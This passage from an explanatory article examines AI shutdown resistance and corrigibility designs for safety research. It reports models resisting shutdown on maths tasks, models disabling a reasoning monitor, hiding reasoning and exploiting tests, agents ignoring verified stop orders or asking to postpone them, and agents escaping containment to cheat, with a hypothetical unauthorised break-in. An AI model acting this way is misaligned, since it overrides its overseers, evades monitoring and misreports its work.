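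Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to rank a future lower if their own strongest preferences were reversed in it. That resembles the incentive to protect a goal, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that models resist changes to their values.

Later work found similar but limited consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models' economic choices were highly transitive, but notes that this is different from being unaffected by details that should make no economic difference. The researchers also trained an open model towards a chosen attitude to risk, then accurately recovered that attitude from its decisions in choices it had not seen in training. Developers can therefore give a model a particular utility function,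 at least for a narrow set of choices.

Consistency is much harder to find when the form of the question changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's wishes to six models and asked about that person's willingness to pay for flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most 330 euros for flight A and 400 for flight B. At fares of 200 and 300, A leaves the traveller 130 euros better off and B only 100, so B would have to be 30 euros cheaper to match A. If the model is then asked to compare the two offers directly and answers that B could cost 20 euros more and still match A, no single utility function fits both answers.

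Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies, mainly between these two kinds of question, even after averaging over repeated answers. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the result is little evidence about any goals of their own. But the discrepancies are a problem for anyone building the travel assistant this way, because which flight ranks best could depend on how the program phrases its questions.

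*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* is the most direct test of whether fitted preferences drive behaviour. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the text won. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. Other language models then compared the texts without being shown the sponsor's offer.

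| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks highly | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea for a strong effort | No such plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better texts, since a plea for effort improved them. They also took some account of what the sponsor would fund, since they wrote worse texts for harmful causes. But the preferences that predicted their choices so well did not measurably increase their effort.

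This is strong evidence that these models don't generally work to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. Their preferences might still influence other decisions, such as which of two actions an agent takes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, model, version and subject, and recommends using them to diagnose a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function.

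### Models that avoid shutdown

Experiments with agents come closer to the behaviour that worries safety researchers. An agent that ignores a limit or avoids shutdown may have a lasting goal, but it may also be pushing too hard to finish its present task or imitating something in its training data. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If someone shuts it down after the task is finished | If the story around the task changes |
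|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal | It still resists if staying on would help the goal | It behaves much the same |
| Over-persistence | It accepts | It behaves much the same while the task is unfinished |
| Imitation | It depends on what similar texts describe | Its behaviour may change a lot |

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and tested whether they would allow a shutdown before finishing it. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later questions anyway. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to eliminate.

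*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the experiment gives some support to this, but notes that nothing in the task could have caused significant harm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models would resist when a lot was at stake. The paper adds that many of the remaining results could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and doubts that the findings tell us much about cases where both the request to shut down and the reasons for it are clear.

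The models always had more problems to solve, so over-persistence is enough to explain the result. Developers reward models for solving problems, and a model that has learned to work around every interruption may treat a shutdown as another interruption. This fits Soares's warning about obstacles, but it doesn't require the model to have a goal beyond finishing the list. Researchers could compare this with a shutdown that comes after the last answer. If a model resisted that too, in many different settings, a lasting goal would be much more plausible.

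### A break-in during a security test

The same three explanations apply to agents that break out of a test. Bengio points to agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on tasks. Their escape suggests over-persistence, because it served the task they were working on.

A misunderstanding could have a similar result. Suppose an agent is testing security in what its instructions call a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. It finds signs that its surroundings are real, but carries on and breaks into a company's system. Over-persistence would explain this too, since the agent is doing the kind of task it was given, and believing it is in a simulation allows it to continue. If it didn't try to conceal its actions, that would be some evidence against a hidden long-term plan, though a system that thinks nobody will object has no reason to hide. Even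 if its goal is temporary, an agent that pursues one task too hard can do serious damage before the task ends.

### Reasoning about future training

Signs of a lasting goal might appear in a model's written reasoning. Rajcic and Søgaard mention studies of this reasoning in which language-model agents formed goals that differed from their instructions. They caution that the results are subjective, because people have to interpret the text, and that it is unclear how likely the behaviour is in real use.

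Reasoning about future training would be a stronger sign of a fixed goal. Suppose a model reasons, unprompted, that its answers during training will shape later models, and chooses an answer that protects the goals it believes its developers want. Over-persistence wouldn't explain this well, because the model is considering what later models will value as well as its present task. This resembles Omohundro's chess robot protecting its goal. But a maximiser of a fixed goal would reason this way whenever the stakes justified the effort, while the model might do so only occasionally. The model might also accept a correction it recognised as coming from its developers. If it had misunderstood what they wanted, though, the same reasoning could preserve a bad goal.

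Imitation would also be a serious possibility. People have written a great deal about AI systems that protect their goals during training, and a model that has read these discussions may reproduce the reasoning when its situation looks similar. Bengio gives a similar explanation for models that protect other models from shutdown. Researchers could test this by removing such texts from the training data and checking whether the reasoning disappears. They could also test whether a model gives up reward to protect the same goal across unrelated tasks, which would be harder to explain as imitation.

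## Designs between tool and maximiser, and what each gives up

Developers can try to build agents that have less reason to protect their goals, whatever makes trained models do so. Researchers have proposed agents that act for their users without simply maximising a fixed utility function. Some search less hard for the highest score, and others have goals that tolerate correction. A developer can also give an agent a narrower task. The designs differ in how useful they remain, which incentives they remove, and how much damage they do when the objective is wrong.

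### Picking at random from the better options

A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might ordinarily take in its place, keeps the top-scoring fraction, and picks one of them at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary actions is harmful. In the worst case, a flawed objective ranks all the harmful actions at the top. They then make up a thousandth of the top tenth, so a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing one. A maximiser with the same objective would always choose one.

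If the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, stricter selection soon adds much more risk than benefit.

| Picks from | Average score | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary actions | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top tenth | 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top hundredth | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |
| Top ten-thousandth | 99.995 | Certain |

Taylor proved a general version of this bound, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The expected cost is at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour when picking from the top tenth, and at most 100 times when picking from the top hundredth. No other strategy with the same guarantee does better.

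This can work without anyone knowing which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely to be fine, but someone who optimises as hard as possible may be left with only bad options.

The bound helps much less when good plans are rare. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer has to pick from about the top billionth of plans to find it. The bound then doesn't rule out the quantilizer choosing a harmful plan every time, even if only one ordinary plan in a billion is harmful. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to jobs people already do fairly well than to problems nobody has solved.

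Risk also builds up over many decisions. If choices are independent, a person who does harm 1 time in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of doing harm at least once in 1,000 decisions. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth each time could have a 63% chance. If a disaster takes ten unusual steps and each becomes ten times as likely, the full sequence could become ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that costs are independent in a certain sense.

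The protection a quantilizer offers depends on which actions are common in its base distribution. A quantilizer that imitates cautious travel agents will rarely book a fifteen-minute connection, but one that imitates programmers in 2026 may well launch an autonomous agent, because programmers do so every day. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends Turner's results on power to a set of decision rules that includes quantilizers whose base distribution weights every option equally. That distribution contains no information about which options people would find bizarre, so it lacks the protection that human behaviour is supposed to provide.

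Companies already limit optimisation in a related way when they train language models, by penalising a model for moving too far from the one they started with. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the results fall further short of the ideal when the reward model has larger errors or the penalty is weaker. Combining several reward models helps unless they share the same errors. Best-of-n sampling has a bound much like a quantilizer's, since taking the best of ten answers makes any given answer at most ten times as likely. These limits reduce the damage from a bad objective, but someone still has to decide how strong to make them, which Goldilocks' Law from Marklund and colleagues leaves open.

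### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set target. With a target of −400, the travel assistant could choose flight A or B and stop searching before it found D's impossible connection. This seems safer than maximising, but Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximiser. A maximiser would achieve at least as much expected utility, so becoming one can be an easy way to reach the target.

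A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer, wants to win an expected nine paperclips on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses the offer. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

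Other commenters pointed out that Sally could plan to refuse the nine paperclips. That avoids the rewriting, but in this game it also makes her behave exactly like a maximiser. Armstrong's argument shows that satisficing isn't reliably safe, but it doesn't show that every satisficer will become a maximiser, because one that has already reached its target has no particular reason to change. The main weakness is that the definition doesn't specify how to choose among acceptable options, which include Flight D and building a maximiser.

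MIRI notes that a quantilizer may avoid this problem. Maximising can be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer has little reason to delegate to a maximiser if people would rarely do so. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes another remedy, making the expected result equal to a target rather than letting it exceed the target. With a target of −390, the travel assistant could choose between A and B by tossing a coin. It would gain nothing from a higher score, but it would still need a sensible target and a correct way of scoring the result.

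### Paying an agent for being switched off

In *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the term, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky (2015) tried to design a goal that would make an agent accept correction. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and neither to prevent nor to cause the press. Any agents it builds should do the same. It should also repair the button if it breaks, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

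One approach they examined was utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed earlier. It compensates the agent for whatever it loses by shutting down. Recall the system that gets a utility of 1 for finishing its task, faces a 10% chance of shutdown, and can disable the switch at a cost of 0.01. If the programmers give it 1 point whenever someone switches it off, its options are worth

- Allow shutdown: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1
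- Prevent shutdown: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The system now leaves the switch alone, but only if the bonus is almost exactly right. At 0.8 points, allowing shutdown is worth only 0.98, so the system disables the switch. At 1.2 points, it does best by pressing the button itself. The method therefore recalculates the bonus for each situation.

Even if the agent is compensated exactly in utility for being shut down, it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If the wire to the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.001, the agent leaves it broken, because it gains nothing from a working button. If moving to a faster server would add 0.005 but cut off the button, it moves. It also has no reason to put a button in any program it builds. Nayebi says these methods remove some shutdown incentives but ensure neither honesty nor obedience in the agent's successors.

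Soares and colleagues also proved a more general result. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a related one, and he explains both in plain terms in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). If an agent is exactly indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, then under conditions that look harmless, the slightest improvement to either outcome gives it a preference, so it will rarely stay indifferent for long. These proofs assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

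### Putting obedience above the task

A designer might reward the agent for obeying, but the agent will still disobey when the task is worth more than the reward. If obeying an order to stop is worth 100 points, the travel assistant obeys when the booking it has to abandon is worth 50 points but keeps going when the booking is worth 150. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that utilities add up in this way if preferences about obeying are independent of preferences about the task. No fixed reward for obedience is then large enough for every possible task.

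The paper recommends giving the shutdown order absolute priority. The assistant first compares options by whether they obey the order, and considers the flights only to break ties. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of smaller gains adds up to the larger one. The assistant must also learn that being off is good after the user says "shut down" and bad otherwise. The paper warns that this rule is easy to state but hard to learn from people's choices.

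Absolute priority can also make an agent useless. If the assistant could always reduce its chance of missing an order by checking its messages again, it would check forever and never book a flight.

Nayebi avoids infinite values by putting a limit on the reward for the task. The agent has five scores, ranked in this order:

1. Deference: it waits for a person's approval.
2. Switch access: it keeps the off switch working.
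3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Low impact: it avoids closing off future options.
5. The task itself.

Each score has a weight, and the weights must be far enough apart. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, for example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can meet the conditions. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14 points. Lying, causing side effects and doing the task better could together raise it by at most 13, so the agent waits for approval however good the booking is.

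Nayebi proves that this works exactly for a single decision, even if the human is irrational or has information the agent lacks. In some of these cases, an agent in the ordinary off-switch game would bypass its user. If the agent has to learn the scores and makes small errors, its chance of misbehaving grows in proportion to those errors.

The result for longer tasks is weaker than it looks, because it covers only agents that could hardly plan a task with many steps. It requires three safety margins, each larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. But the smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that sum. The conditions can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must value the next step at less than a ninth of the present one.

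Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all the 2015 requirements in certain environments where an agent can rewrite its own reward. But the five weighted scores also add up to a single number, so if the design is safer, that must be because of what the scores measure rather than how many there are.

Nayebi's design gives up a lot of speed because its best policy is to wait for approval every time. It depends less on a correct task objective than a maximiser does, but it needs accurate scores for obedience, honesty and side effects. Nayebi accepts that these scores are harder to produce for agents that use tools for hours than for short chats. No program can check whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, but Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

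### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse correction

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to keep an agent fully useful. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can go straight to its target, or detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Hudson gives the agent a way to refuse requests without penalty, so the detour is no longer worthwhile. He then gives each action the score it would have earned if the agent had refused every request, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores might be as follows.

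| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |

The best action is now to go straight to the target and accept shutdown. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses an action and considers no later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal afterwards. The score is a prediction of long-term results, so the agent can still plan ahead.

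Hudson proves that this method can change nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts corrections sent through approved channels, and that the agent performs just as well until a correction arrives. The method also lets people interrupt an action halfway through. A further version penalises building agents that don't accept correction, but it assumes a known list of the actions that would build such agents.

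In simple grid experiments, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended in the shutdown test, while agents trained by standard methods almost never did. Hudson also asked three language models to solve programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73.4% of the time when the prompt told them they could, and 1.0% of the time when it gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to hide their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

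The models still cheated in 92.2% of cases. The theory predicts this, because the transformation preserves the original goal, including its flaws. The transformation makes a bad objective easier to correct but doesn't limit the damage done before anyone notices. The experiment only described the new goal to the models in a prompt, so it doesn't show what they would learn from being trained on it.

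The method also relies on the agent's prediction of what would happen if it refused. If it predicts wrongly, it may choose badly even with a perfect goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could disable a channel by accident, and that the new goal doesn't strictly discourage blocking a correction when the agent loses nothing by doing so. Whoever controls the approved channel can also redirect a helpful agent towards their own ends.

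### No preference between stopping early and stopping late

Thornley drops the assumption of complete preferences. The proposed agent ranks outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but has no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. It may prefer a good report to a bad one if both take an hour, but it chooses at random between a one-hour report and a two-hour report, however much better the second would be. Thornley calls this rule POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

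Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent acts as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* includes a test that shows the difference, in which an agent summarising a legal case can put some of its effort into a script that makes a late shutdown more likely.

| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
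|---|---|---|---|
| Just write | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script too | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

A maximiser writes the script, but a POST agent doesn't, because the script lowers the quality of the summary by two points whether shutdown comes early or late.

This doesn't depend on the agent having good aims. Thornley argues that even an agent devoted to making paperclips would allow shutdown. This may also be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, which requires the agent to understand what people count as resistance. For example, it would have to understand that manipulating users into leaving it on counts, but pleasing them with good work doesn't.

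Training gave these agents less reward each time they repeated an earlier choice of shutdown time. The agents couldn't remember their earlier choices, so they did best by choosing at random. After this training, four language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters scored 0.65 to 0.88 on a measure of randomness that is 0 for a fixed choice and 1 for a fair coin. Ordinarily trained models scored below 0.06. The POST models still picked the better piece of work almost every time.

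In new tests like the one with the script, the share of answers in which the model gave something up to change the time of shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. The drop was 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain. This is an improvement, but the training didn't eliminate the behaviour. The researchers reran these experiments in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results.

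The main objection is that performance suffers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an agent that collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game 1,000. A POST agent chooses each half the time and collects about 500 on average, while an ordinary agent collects all 1,000. The usefulness measure in the experiments does not capture this loss because it compares each result only with the best one for a game of that length. A travel assistant built this way might not renew its own server subscription before a trip, even if the traveller would gladly pay for it.

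*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also doubts that such a strong measure is necessary. A dog may want to eat what it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to, and an agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise shut down when asked. That is plausible for an agent with roughly the right values, but Thornley's proposal is meant as a backup in case training produces the wrong ones.

Hudson raises a different problem, that a POST agent ignores how likely each shutdown time is. If there is a tiny chance that the agent will keep running after a shutdown order, it may plan as if that were certain. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies in *Can we prevent such an agent from having a preference to create* that copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that training a different kind of agent would be difficult and easier for people to notice.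 This reply is weaker if the agent can use an existing model that never had POST training.

### Giving an agent less to do

Developers can also reduce an agent's incentives by limiting its task, without changing how it chooses. For example, scoring only the next trip removes most of the travel assistant's reason to keep itself running, but it also makes the assistant ignore the voucher that put flight A ahead of B, which leaves the traveller 25 points worse off.

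A limit on resources has a similar drawback. Comparing only ten of 100 itineraries protects the traveller from impossible connections, but it loses 40 points on average if all the listings are sound. The limit is therefore worth having when the programmer doubts the formula, though it wastes points if the formula is right. A spending limit involves the same trade-off. An assistant that may pay only for tickets can't rent a server, but it also can't buy a cheap data service that would find better fares.

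Approval is most valuable before irreversible steps. For the research agents in *Closing the empirical loop*, approving every step, at ten minutes each, would add twelve hours. If only two steps were irreversible, approving just those would add twenty minutes. That saving depends on reviewers being available when the agent needs them.

The agent also has to recognise irreversible steps. One way, suggested by Nayebi's low-impact score, is to measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Suppose those goals are to take the train instead, to keep 300 euros for something else, and to let the user switch the agent off. A non-refundable ticket rules out the first two but doesn't affect the third, so if each lost goal counts as 1, the average change is 2/3. A ticket with free cancellation changes almost nothing. The agent could ask the user only when the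 average change exceeds some threshold, such as 1/2.

This can fail if the list of goals omits something important, or if the effects of many small steps add up to a large one. Sending one email to an airline may be harmless, but sending a thousand could get the traveller banned. A separate predictor such as Scientist AI could estimate these combined effects, if it were accurate enough.

### How developers strike the balance

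Microsoft has published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is close to the ranked objectives above, but written in plain language instead of mathematical weights. When the article appeared, Microsoft had not used the draft in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

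The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies more on limiting the task. An agent should work within a scope agreed with its user, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and any budgets or approvals. Every scope must include a time limit or a completion condition, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Under the spec, models also should not pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as ends in themselves.

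Written rules like these don't ensure that models obey. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7%.

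Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When a request included a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, the same model treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. A rule that ranks human control above the task is meant to prevent this behaviour. But the models often gave no reason, and the reasons they did give may not be why they continued.

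An agent that obeys requests to stop may also obey fake ones. Without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23.0% of genuine requests on one set of tasks, compared with none when it could check, but it stopped for only one of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4.0% of genuine requests and stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without a way to check who is asking trade ignoring genuine requests for obeying fake ones, or the reverse. All designs that accept correction have this problem, because they need a reliable way to tell an authorised correction from an attack.

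### The designs compared

| Design | Usefulness it keeps | Incentives it removes | Dependence on a correct objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Most of it when good plans are common, little when they are rare | The incentive to choose extreme plans that people rarely attempt | Low for a few decisions, higher for many |
| Satisficer | Enough to reach its target | None reliably | High, because a harmful plan can also reach the target |
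| Utility indifference | Nearly all | The incentive to prevent or cause shutdown, but the agent may still neglect its button | High until someone presses the button |
| Ranked objectives | Less, because the agent waits for approval | Incentives to disobey, lie or take irreversible steps | Low for the task, high for the safety scores |
| Corrigibility transformation | Nearly all until a correction arrives | The incentive to resist approved corrections | High until someone corrects the goal |
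| POST | Loses whatever the agent could gain by running longer | The incentive to pay for an earlier or later shutdown | Low for allowing shutdown, high for everything it does before |
| Limits on the task | Loses long-term gains, wide searches and some time | Much of the incentive to gather resources or keep running | Moderate, because the limits cap the damage |
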